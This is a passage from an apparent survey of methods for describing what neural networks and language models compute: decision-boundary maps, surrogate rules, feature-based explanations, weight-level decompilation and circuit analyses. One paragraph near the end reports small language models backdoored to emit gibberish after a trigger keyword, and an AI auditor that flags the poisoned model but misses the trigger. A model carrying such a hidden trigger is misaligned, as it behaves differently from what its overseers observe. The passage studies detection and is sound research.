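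Li and colleagues then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on the new strings often changed a lot. Some heads consistently attended to the positions that broke the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less after the change. Other heads switched their preference depending on the last bracket, and models with these heads followed the rule more after the change, although having such a head also predicted that a model would follow the rule.

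This reversal appears only when the researchers classify the heads by their attention on the new strings. When they classify them by their attention on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, removing either kind tends to weaken the rule. A quarter of the heads that switched their preference on familiar strings consistently favoured the rule-breaking positions on new ones, so a correct description of a head may stop being true when the data changes.

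In a second experiment, 79 larger models learned to turn English statements into questions. A head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted which models would use the grammatical rule on new sentences, with a score of 0.76. Removing these heads changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point. Such a head was therefore useful evidence that a model probably followed the grammatical rule, but the claim that the head caused the model to do so failed the test.

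Both experiments required many models trained on the same task and two candidate rules that the researchers knew in advance. Someone describing a single language model usually has neither.

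## Mapping the decision boundaries of language models used as classifiers

Researchers can map a model's decision boundary from its answers to many inputs, without looking inside it, so misleading attention patterns don't affect the map. Mahajne and Moldwin could colour the whole plane of internal states because their transformer had only two dimensions. With a language model, researchers have to take the plane's two dimensions from the task instead.

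### Drawing a boundary with a prompt

A language model can act as a classifier if its prompt contains some labelled examples followed by an unlabelled case. Learning the task from the prompt in this way, without any change to the model's weights, is known as in-context learning. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) used pairs of numbers as examples, each labelled with a word. For instance, a prompt might contain the pair 64 and 24 labelled "Bar" and the pair 96 and 49 labelled "Foo", followed by a new pair for the model to label.

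To draw a map, they kept the examples fixed and varied only the new pair. They laid a 50-by-50 grid of points over the area the examples covered, prompted the model once for each of the 2,500 points, and coloured each point by the answer. For open models, they compared the scores of the two label words, and for closed models, they used the word the model produced. The boundary runs between neighbouring points with different colours.

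The number of prompts grows quickly with the number of values in each input. A grid this fine would need 6.25 million prompts for inputs with four values.

### Ragged regions in the models of 2024

The models tested included open models from the Llama and Mistral families, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They classified three kinds of data: two clusters that a straight line can separate, a small circle inside a larger one, and two interlocking half-moons. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained four classical classifiers on the same kind of data: a decision tree, a small neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method, which takes a vote among the five closest examples.

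The classical methods drew clean boundaries between the two clusters, while the language models produced fragmented regions, with patches of one answer inside the area of the other, even with 128 examples that a straight line could separate.

The language models' test accuracy barely reflected how irregular their decision boundaries were. With more examples, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B improved about as much as that of the support vector machine and the neural network, but their maps did not become smoother. The test points came from the same clusters as the examples, so a stray patch in the empty space around the clusters would rarely cause an error.

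The table lists the changes that Zhao and colleagues tried.

| Change | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Larger model | No clear trend in smoothness |
| More examples, from 8 up to 256 | Still fragmented |
| Same 32 examples in a different order | Regions move |
| Different words as labels | Regions change, and some answers flip |
| Weights stored with 4 bits instead of 8 | Answers flip where the model was least certain |
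| Fine-tuning on the examples in the prompt | Still fragmented |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 other classification tasks | Smoother, unless only the output layer changes |
| Adding labels for the most uncertain points | Smoother |

Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B only on pairs of clusters that a line can separate also smoothed its boundaries for circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four labels. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on classification had smooth boundaries too, so the raggedness doesn't seem to be inherent in transformers. *TabPFN* (2022) similarly reports that its transformer, built to classify tables of data, learns rather smooth functions. Smooth boundaries can still be wrong, though, and *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) found no evidence that this model can detect a pattern that repeats at regular intervals.

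The last row of the table is a form of active learning, which uses the model's own uncertainty to choose which examples to add. Zhao and colleagues mapped the grid, picked uncertain points that were far apart, added them to the prompt with their correct labels, and repeated. This gave smoother maps and higher accuracy than adding random points. But the labels came from a logistic regression model that already classified the data perfectly, so the method needs a reliable source of labels near the true boundary.

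Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by looking at the maps rather than measuring it. They also report ragged boundaries on six text tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. For these tasks, they converted each text into a vector, reduced it to two coordinates with t-SNE, and put only the coordinates in the prompt. Since t-SNE can badly distort the arrangement of points, these maps provide little evidence of how the model classifies sentences.

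### Tests on newer models

All of these models are now several generations old. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) ran a similar grid test on Claude Opus 4.6, using 20 two-dimensional tasks that included spirals and checkerboards. They gave the model 60 examples and asked it to classify each point on a 20-by-20 grid. They did this ten times, with the grid points in a different order each time, and kept the most common answer for each point.

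Among 252 versions of classical classifiers, the best match for Claude's map was a Gaussian process, which tends to give nearby points the same label. It agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid points, and most of the disagreements were near the boundaries. Copying the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. The closest matches for Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, were also distance-based methods. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern in text classification, where language models agreed slightly more with nearest-neighbour classifiers than with classifiers trained by gradient descent.

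It is hard to tell from this whether boundaries have become smoother since 2024, because taking the most common of ten answers removes many stray ones, and a grid of 400 points can miss patches that a grid of 2,500 would show.

### When the answer is a whole text

The grid method works for answers of one word. If the answer can be a whole passage, finding the exact boundary means finding the two most probable passages for each prompt, among more candidates than any computer could list. Liang and colleagues propose an approximation based on what they call the decision potential surface. It assigns each prompt x a height:

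```
height(x) = ( log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x) )²
```

Here y₁ and y₂ are the most probable and second most probable complete answers. If their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.25, the height is (log 2)², or about 0.48. When the two probabilities are equal, the height is zero, so the decision boundary is the contour at height zero. At a height of 4, the top answer is about seven times as probable as the next one.

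For a single-token answer, an open model provides all the probabilities at once, so one can calculate the height directly. For longer answers, Liang and colleagues sample K answers from the model, calculate the probability of each, and use the two most probable distinct answers. The estimate is exact if the sample contains the model's two most probable answers.

They give several bounds on the error. The main one is

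```
error ≤ 2R² √( log(4/δ) / 2K )
```

where R is the gap in log probability between the most and least probable answers in the sample. They state that it holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, minus a small correction for the chance of missing the top answer.

This bound is false as stated. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages, to the largest of a set of values. It also assumes that the second most probable answer is no harder to find than the first. Suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.5, the second has 0.0005, and a billion others share the rest equally. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound gives an error of at most about 40 with 95% confidence. But there is a 61% chance that the sample misses the second answer, and the error is then about 380.

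Another of their bounds does hold. In its simplest form, if the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the estimate is exact with a probability of at least

```
1 − (1 − p₁)^K − (1 − p₂)^K
```

In the example above, 95% confidence would take about 6,000 samples. The bound shows that the method depends on the second answer being common enough to turn up.

In experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers measured how far smaller samples were from a reference of 20,000 samples. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 in 90% of cases. An error of 64 is still large near a boundary, where a prompt with two equally probable answers could get a height of 64, as if one answer were about 3,000 times as probable as the other. The reference is also only a larger sample, so it may miss the same answers as the smaller samples.

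Long answers are much harder. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers averaging 7,505 tokens, the top answer had a mean probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹³, so seeing such an answer again would take more than a trillion samples on average. For answers this long, Liang and colleagues recommend examining one token at a time.

A boundary between two passages may also be of little interest, because many near-ties may be between two ways of phrasing the same answer. Where the height was below 0.1, the wording of the top two answers differed by about 15% on average, compared with 32% across all prompts with heights below 10. (The paper's appendix describes the low heights as high confidence, which contradicts its own definition.)

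Liang and colleagues also drew the surface for several models. On harmful prompts, it was flatter and smoother after safety training. The surface became jagged when they made a model forget the Harry Potter books without also training it to retain other text. They calculated the heights at real prompts, used UMAP to arrange those prompts on the page, and interpolated between them. The apparent smoothness therefore depends partly on which prompts UMAP placed side by side. The surface also doesn't show which answer the model ranks first, so describing a region would require reading the answers as well.

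### How a description grows with each irregularity

Even a correct and complete map of a ragged boundary is hard to put into words. The invented map below illustrates this, with F for "Foo" and a dot for "Bar".

```
x =    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8

y = 8  .  .  .  .  F  F  F  F
y = 7  .  .  F  .  F  F  F  F
y = 6  .  .  .  .  .  F  F  F
y = 5  .  .  .  .  F  F  F  F
y = 4  .  .  .  .  F  F  .  F
y = 3  .  F  F  .  F  F  F  F
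y = 2  .  .  .  .  .  .  F  F
y = 1  .  .  .  .  F  F  F  F
```

A describer could start with a single rule, then add exceptions, beginning with those that correct the most points.

| Clauses | Clause added | Points correct, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Foo" if x is at least 5, otherwise "Bar" | 57 (89%) |
| 2 | except "Bar" at y = 2 if x is 5 or 6 | 59 (92%) |
| 3 | except "Foo" at y = 3 if x is 2 or 3 | 61 (95%) |
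| 4 | except "Foo" at x = 3, y = 7 | 62 (97%) |
| 5 | except "Bar" at x = 5, y = 6 | 63 (98%) |
| 6 | except "Bar" at x = 7, y = 4 | 64 (100%) |

The first clause correctly describes 57 points, and the other five together add only seven. If a map of 50 by 50 points had exceptions of the same size and at the same rate, an exact description would need about 195 exception clauses, making it little more than a list of the points.

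A short text can't describe every decision map exactly, however well it is written. There are 2^2,500 possible two-colour maps of 2,500 points but only about 2^1,561 texts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so most of the possible maps have no exact description of that length. Real maps are far more regular than random ones, but an exact description still needs a separate clause for each patch that follows no pattern.

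A description of a decision boundary can sometimes be shorter if it gives a procedure instead of tracing the boundary. "Copy the label of the nearest example" is one clause, no matter how jagged the boundary is. But a reader needs the 60 examples to apply this rule, and it mispredicts Claude Opus 4.6's labels at about 36 of the 400 grid points.

How many exceptions to include depends on the purpose. The one-clause rule would be enough to predict most answers, but not to find prompts where a small change flips the answer. Researchers face the same choice when they replace a model with a simpler surrogate and measure how often the two agree.

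### Slices and moving boundaries

A description of a two-dimensional map may also not hold for inputs with more dimensions. Garnelo and Czarnecki repeated their comparison on 11 benchmark datasets, mostly with more than two columns, after dropping some whose labels Claude seemed to have memorised. This time the closest of the 252 classical methods agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of its answers.

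Another experiment used the same two-dimensional tasks but represented each point as 4 to 64 numbers, each a mixture of the original two. The classical methods did as well as before or better, but Claude's accuracy fell rapidly. The points still lay on a plane, so the task was essentially the same, but the "nearest example" description no longer fitted Claude.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks small enough to test every input, so it doesn't need slices. In one task, a model reads a person's age and level of education and judges whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, 1,920 prompts cover every case. The prompts contain no labelled examples, so the model must rely on what it already knows.

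To test whether this boundary moves with the prompt, Mayne and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 reword the question in 50 ways and gave each version to Llama 3.3 70B. The answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. The boundary was much more stable than Zhao and colleagues' maps, which shifted when they reordered the examples. This may be because the model can use general knowledge about income, whereas "Foo" and "Bar" have no meaning outside the prompt. The model was also newer and much larger. A description of the income boundary could therefore apply to many prompts, while a description of a "Foo" and "Bar" map might have to specify the order of the examples.

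Asking a model where its decision boundary is does not reliably replace mapping it. Mayne and colleagues asked seven models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, to revise an input so that the model's own answer would change. On the income task, about 97% of the revisions changed the answer, but they usually altered the input much more than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the revisions changed the answer. Errors in measuring distance can't explain this for o3, which correctly picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials of a separate test.

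Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 40 new points in each of the 20 two-dimensional tasks and to state its rule in words and as a line of code. Its classifications broadly matched the true pattern in ten tasks, but in four of those ten the stated rule described a different boundary.

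## Decision regions restated as rules, words and code

The fidelity of a written rule for a decision region is the share of sampled inputs on which the rule gives the same answer as the model. Like match accuracy for decompiled transformers, it measures agreement with the model rather than whether the answers are correct.

### Ten points and two thresholds

Suppose a model takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The proposed rule is "1 if x is between 0.3 and 0.7, otherwise 0". The table gives made-up outputs for ten values of x.

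| x | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule agrees with the model on nine of the ten points, so its fidelity is 90%. The points at 0.25 and 0.65 count as agreement even though the rule and the model are both wrong there, and the one disagreement is at 0.95, where the rule is right and the model is wrong. Moving the thresholds to 0.2 and 0.6 would make the rule correct on all ten points but lower its fidelity to 70%.

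A fidelity score also needs a baseline. Here the rule "always 0" would score 50%. If a model answered 0 on 95 of 100 inputs, the same rule would score 95% without describing any boundary.

When the model outputs a number instead of a class, researchers usually report R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A perfect match gives an R² of 1. The formula is the same as the one for variance explained by natural language autoencoders.

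Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched the network closely (R² of 0.92), but it predicted the actual costs less well (0.67) than either the network (0.87) or a linear formula fitted directly to the costs (0.78).

People were extracting rules from neural networks long before transformers. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a way to turn trained networks into decision trees in 1995, and Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published another in 2017. Such methods usually collect a network's answers to many inputs and fit a simpler model to them. Since a full description of a complicated function may be just as complicated, methods such as LIME (2016) fit a simple model around one input at a time. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025)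 selects a few of these local models to represent them all. On many problems, five were enough to approximate the original model closely, though a reader also has to know which of the five applies to a given input.

### A sentence as the classifier

Language models can both write a rule in ordinary words and apply it. In *Verbalized Machine Learning*, Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024) train a classifier by changing only a piece of text, such as "if x is above 0.3, class 1", while the language models' weights stay fixed. One model, the learner, receives this text and a data point and replies with a class. Another, the optimiser, receives the text, a batch of ten points, the learner's answers and the correct answers, and rewrites the text. For example, if the batch contains a point at 0.35 that belongs to class 0, the optimiser might raise the threshold to 0.4.

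Most of the experiments used Llama-3 70B and 100 training points. In one task, the points formed two clusters on a plane. After the first batch, the optimiser wrote that points with x > 0 belong to class 2 and points with x < 0 to class 1, which separates the clusters perfectly. But it kept revising, and after 80 steps the text had become a very deep decision tree. An automatic describer would need something to make it stop at the short version, such as the length penalty that Huang and colleagues used to prune their RASP programs.

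The starting text also affects the form of the rule. When the classes lay on two concentric circles and the researchers mentioned that the boundary was a circle, the optimiser only had to adjust a centre and a radius. Without the hint, it produced another decision tree, which classified 95% of the test points correctly, but the same language model did equally well when given just the training examples in its prompt. The written rules helped more with chest X-rays, where GPT-4o identified pneumonia with 74% accuracy, compared with 48% from examples alone.

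Training sometimes fails. In one run on a different task, the optimiser chose a straight line for data that followed a curve and spent the remaining steps adjusting the line. The learner can also make arithmetic errors when it applies a correct formula.

In all these tasks the targets are correct labels, so the method learns a new classifier rather than describing an existing one. To describe another model, one would replace the labels with that model's answers. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that explains models with decision trees, does this to turn an ordinary tree into a surrogate. The training loop could stay the same, but its score would measure fidelity to the model. Training would also no longer be limited to 100 points, because the model can label any input, including extra inputs near the boundary. But if the boundary were as ragged as those Zhao and colleagues mapped, the text might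 keep growing as the optimiser added exceptions.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) applies a similar approach to longer documents, using a set of separate rules in natural language. Its method, too, learns from labelled data.

### Written rules for models that screen for harm

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used language models to write rules describing two existing transformer classifiers, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. Both are language models that judge whether a text is harmful.

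The method starts with single prompts. One was "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which the subject model wrongly classified as harmful. A language model proposes concepts that count for and against that classification. LIME then finds the words that most affected the subject model's answer, and a language model discards any concept that these words don't support. The resulting explanation is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

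To get general rules, a program groups similar concepts from many prompts. A language model suggests labels for each group, and a fact-checking tool picks the label that covers the most concepts. The final rules have the form "harmful IF one concept DESPITE another".

The table gives the share of prompts on which the rules agree with the subject model. The comparison method, GELPE, builds a decision tree from important words.

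| Test set | Granite Guardian: written rules | Granite Guardian: word tree | LlamaGuard: written rules | LlamaGuard: word tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
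| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The highest scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are weak evidence for the rules because both benchmarks consist of harmful requests. A rule that labeled everything harmful would match any competent screening model on most of them. XSTest is a harder test because it mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the written rules scored only 0.74 and 0.60 on it.

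On six of the seven sets, the word tree agreed with LlamaGuard at least as often as the written rules did. But a surrogate that nearly always gives the same answer can still score high on agreement. On XSTest, the word tree's F1 score was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for the written rules, which suggests that the tree called very few prompts harmful.

Gajcin and colleagues also altered the prompts. When they surrounded texts from OpenAIMod with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. A faithful description of Granite Guardian should have become less accurate too, so this result counts against the rules as a surrogate, although Gajcin and colleagues present the rules' stability as a strength.

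The rules were also hard for people to use. In a study with 18 participants, those who had seen the written rules correctly predicted the subject model's verdict on XSTest prompts 60% of the time, and those who had seen the word tree did so 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

If a language model applies the rules instead, it may get the answers right without using them. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the answers of text classifiers with and without explanations. The classifiers had misclassified half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations usually added little. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation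 method associated "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and another associated it with "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both led to a score of 0.712.

Replacing the class names with codes didn't solve the problem, because a fake explanation that only revealed which class each code stood for beat all the real methods. Rules about harm could have a similar weakness, because a language model that decides whether a prompt contains "a dangerous request" is making much of the harm judgement itself. Removing the rules, or replacing them with another model's, would show how much they contribute.

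### Essay scores rebuilt from measurable features

Surrogates that use measured features avoid the problem of interpreting words. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained six essay scorers based on DeBERTa, a transformer related to BERT. They had about 12,700 school essays on each of three topics. For each topic, one model scored expression and another scored conventions such as grammar. These models were trained to predict human scores, and the surrogates then had to predict the DeBERTa models' scores.

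A program measured 61 features of each essay, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the overlap between neighbouring sentences. Hemenway and Wolfe compared four ways of predicting the scores from these features.

| Surrogate | Share of variance reproduced |
|---|---|
| Regression on six groups of features chosen in advance | 33–57% |
| Regression on clusters of correlated features | 26–55% |
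| Regression on factors found by factor analysis | 43–86% |
| Random forest on the separate features | 81–95% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest was tested on essays it had not seen, whereas the three regressions had the easier task of predicting the essays used to fit them. The forest's errors were still not tiny, since reproducing 81% of the variance leaves a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations of DeBERTa's scores, and reproducing 95% leaves 0.22.

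The three weaker surrogates are also the easiest to read. The forest has 100 trees, each up to ten questions deep, so it could have as many as 102,400 end points. Hemenway and Wolfe summarised it with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature changes each prediction. The top feature for all six scorers was "cohesion strength", which combines the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so its importance may partly reflect essay length. The feature ranking is readable, but it is not a surrogate, because nobody could calculate an essay's score from it.

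The ranking pointed to a possible fault in the conventions scorers. Features that a researcher had matched to the marking guide accounted for 90–95% of the importance of the top 15 features for the expression scorers, but only 12–18% for the conventions scorers. Those scorers might reward connected, well-developed essays more than correct grammar. But the program checked only a few kinds of grammar and punctuation error, so the forest may have lacked good measures of what DeBERTa was responding to. The matching may also have left out relevant features.

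Features from inside the model can give much shorter rules. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, studied language models fine-tuned to classify short texts, for example as spam or toxic. A program translates the model's internal states into vocabulary words and looks for words whose presence best separates the two answers. It then fits a weight to each:

```
score  = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + w_K c_K      (c = 1 if the word is present)
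answer = "yes" if score > 0, otherwise "no"
```

Across six tasks, one internal word reproduced 76.7% of the model's answers on average, and 16 words reproduced 88.8%. A rule based on 16 words from the text itself reproduced only about 72%. The internal words often don't occur in the text. In a complaint that a film was "soooo bad", the program found "amazing" in the internal state at "soooo", but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it.

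On 281 test examples where the subject model was wrong, the 16-word rules gave the same wrong answer only 66.2% of the time, below their average agreement. Much of the overall agreement therefore comes from cases in which the rules and the model are both right.

### Formulas written by a language model

A program fitted the surrogates for the essay scorers and text classifiers, but a language model can also write a surrogate as a formula. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this with 32 models that predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about a patient. Eight of the models were based on small neural networks trained in the usual way, and none was a transformer. GPT-6 Astra wrote code that submitted invented patients to the models and received predictions, but it could not look inside them.

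Astra's formulas had an average R² of 0.976 across all the models and 0.941 for the neural networks, compared with 0.959 and 0.925 for a standard formula fitted by an analyst. Astra's formulas were much longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42, so they were easier to test than to read.

Liu and Yang also planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a reversed effect of age. Astra reported the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script designed to find such flaws caught all 24. However, of the problems Astra reported that a program could check, 60% failed a test against the model's average behaviour. Most of these were real effects too small to pass. Astra usually listed the planted flaw first, but a user would still have to sort the serious problems from the minor ones.

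*Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers using simulated networks, found that language models with a calculator audited networks equally well whether or not they could see the weights, since experiments on the network's outputs were enough.

### Python recovered from a network's weights

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave agents a network's weights but told them not to run the network. The network plays a miniature version of Breakout, an arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. It has 600 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and 20,486 weights.

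GPT-6 Astra wrote this network's weights directly rather than training it to play. Researchers at MIT had reported this ability shortly before. The network is not a transformer. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and many of those are so large that the units they feed act like on/off switches.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra independently translated the network into Python. They had its weights and the game's source code, and could use Python to analyse the weights. In simplified form, both described this strategy:

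```python
def choose_move(ball, trail, paddle):
    direction = ball.column - trail.column
    target = landing_column(ball, direction)   # includes bounces off walls
    if target < paddle.column:
        return "left"
    if target > paddle.column:
        return "right"
    return "stay"
```

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They averaged 502.9 points across 1,000 games, the same as the network. The strategy ignores the bricks, as the network does.

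The agents also decompiled three weaker networks written by other language models, including one that averaged only about one point. The resulting programs matched their networks in every state tested, even when the networks made bad moves. The success with Astra's network didn't depend on a model recognising its own work, since GPT-5.6 Sol also decompiled it perfectly, though it could not write a strong Breakout network itself.

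The networks' unusual weights probably made the task much easier, as with the transformers that Tracr compiles. The table compares the two best of the written networks with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the points it scores.

| Network | Weights that are not zero | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
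| Trained by reinforcement learning | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Goworek and colleagues report decompiling only written networks. They also showed Astra the weights of trained networks, but asked it only to identify the game each one played, without tools. Astra named familiar games correctly every time. On three new networks, it recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found the nine holes but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player had to stand still to hit one. A person can also see the layout in a simple heat map of the first layer.

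Astra had neither Python nor the game's source code in this test, so these results don't show that trained networks are impossible to decompile. Huang and colleagues obtained short programs from many trained transformers, but their method ran each model repeatedly to find which connections it could remove.

### What agreement on a sample leaves open

High fidelity justifies using a surrogate to predict the model on inputs like those in the test. If the two agree on all n inputs drawn independently at random, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. For 49,189 inputs, that would be roughly one in 16,000. But successive states of a game are not independent, and the calculation does not cover states that the sampling never produces.

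The program for Astra's Breakout network comes from the weights, which gives it further support. The units that choose the move always switch fully on or off, so the program matches the network even on boards that cannot occur in a game. Opus 5.5's network has smaller weights in these units and can be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur.

Most surrogates have no such backing, and their fidelity can fall sharply outside the usual range. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices on data from the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65 in that range but 0.29 for the lowest tenth of incomes.

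Behaviour that depends on a rare trigger is even easier to miss. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to write gibberish after a certain keyword. A surrogate could match such a model almost perfectly on ordinary text without reproducing the gibberish. Astra compared the weights of a poisoned model with those of a clean one and identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoning had continued throughout training. It never found the keyword or described what the keyword did.

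Agreement on answers also does not show that a surrogate reaches them in the same way as the model. Gao and colleagues kept their 16-word rules fixed but used a small separate model to predict from the text which words were present in the classifier's internal state. Fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though many of the predictions were wrong. When they also trained the small model on the classifier's final answers, fidelity reached 93.3%, but its F1 score for identifying the words in the internal state fell from 0.686 to 0.655.

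They also tested the rules by finding the internal word that contributed most to a rule's score and deleting the parts of the text where it had appeared. This moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction an average of 12 percentage points more often than random deletions did. The result supports a connection between the rule and the classifier, but deleting text can change many internal words at once. Hemenway and Wolfe report no intervention on the essay scorers. Their forest runs entirely outside DeBERTa and could predict the scores equally well even if DeBERTa never computed anything like cohesion.

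## Automated explanations compared with published human analyses

One way to check an automated explanation is to compare it with one that experts have already worked out. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for circuits, the subsets of heads and feed-forward layers that carry out one task. They built an agent that designs its own experiments, and its explanations often resembled the published ones. When they investigated why, they found that the resemblance proves much less than it seems to.

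### How GPT-2 picks Mary over John

The best-known of these circuits predicts the name that should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of such sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained the circuit in three steps: it finds all the names so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one left.

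They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | word after the first "John" | first "John" | Records which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | word after the first "John" | Sends the same signal by another route |
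| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one head passes directly to a chosen part of the model, and took the replacement values from the same sentence with three unrelated names. For three heads, called name movers, patching the direct path to the output greatly reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five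 outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that control where the name movers attend. Patching the four S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, the model kept 87% of the lead. Wang and colleagues also correctly predicted from this account that if the model rejects repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favored the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another "John" instead did not hurt performance.

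The researchers acknowledged gaps in their account. Removing all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They also searched deliberately for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and found some. For lack of time, they skipped some of the checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and they didn't investigate how the induction heads produce their signal. The account is therefore an incomplete reference for grading an agent's explanations.

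### An agent that designs its own experiments

Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the list of components in a circuit, so it had to explain the circuit but not find it. For each component, the agent received 20 example prompts, the token position to study, and some initial results. It could then request three kinds of evidence:

- the head's attention pattern, with the first token removed and the other weights rescaled to reduce the effect of attention sinks
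- the logit lens, which translates a component's output directly into scores for vocabulary words
- activation patching between any two prompts, including prompts that the agent wrote itself

In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, listed several hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the descriptions by function, separately for each token position.

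In one run, the agent examined head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the name movers. It observed that the head attended to the person who was not giving anything and strongly promoted that person's name. To test whether this depended on the verb, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also changed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action by attending to whoever is not acting.

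This description attributes the work of several heads to one. In the published account, a name mover head copies the name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads reduce its attention to "John". The agent had no tool for path patching, so it could not easily have identified which other heads influenced this one.

Haklay and colleagues also tested a one-shot baseline. The same language model received results from all the tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and described each component without requesting more results.

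### Six published analyses and three measures of accuracy

Both systems analysed six circuits that researchers had already described. The last column of the table gives the share of components in the largest published group, which is the score a system would get by giving every component the same label.

| Task | Subject model | Components | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
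| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
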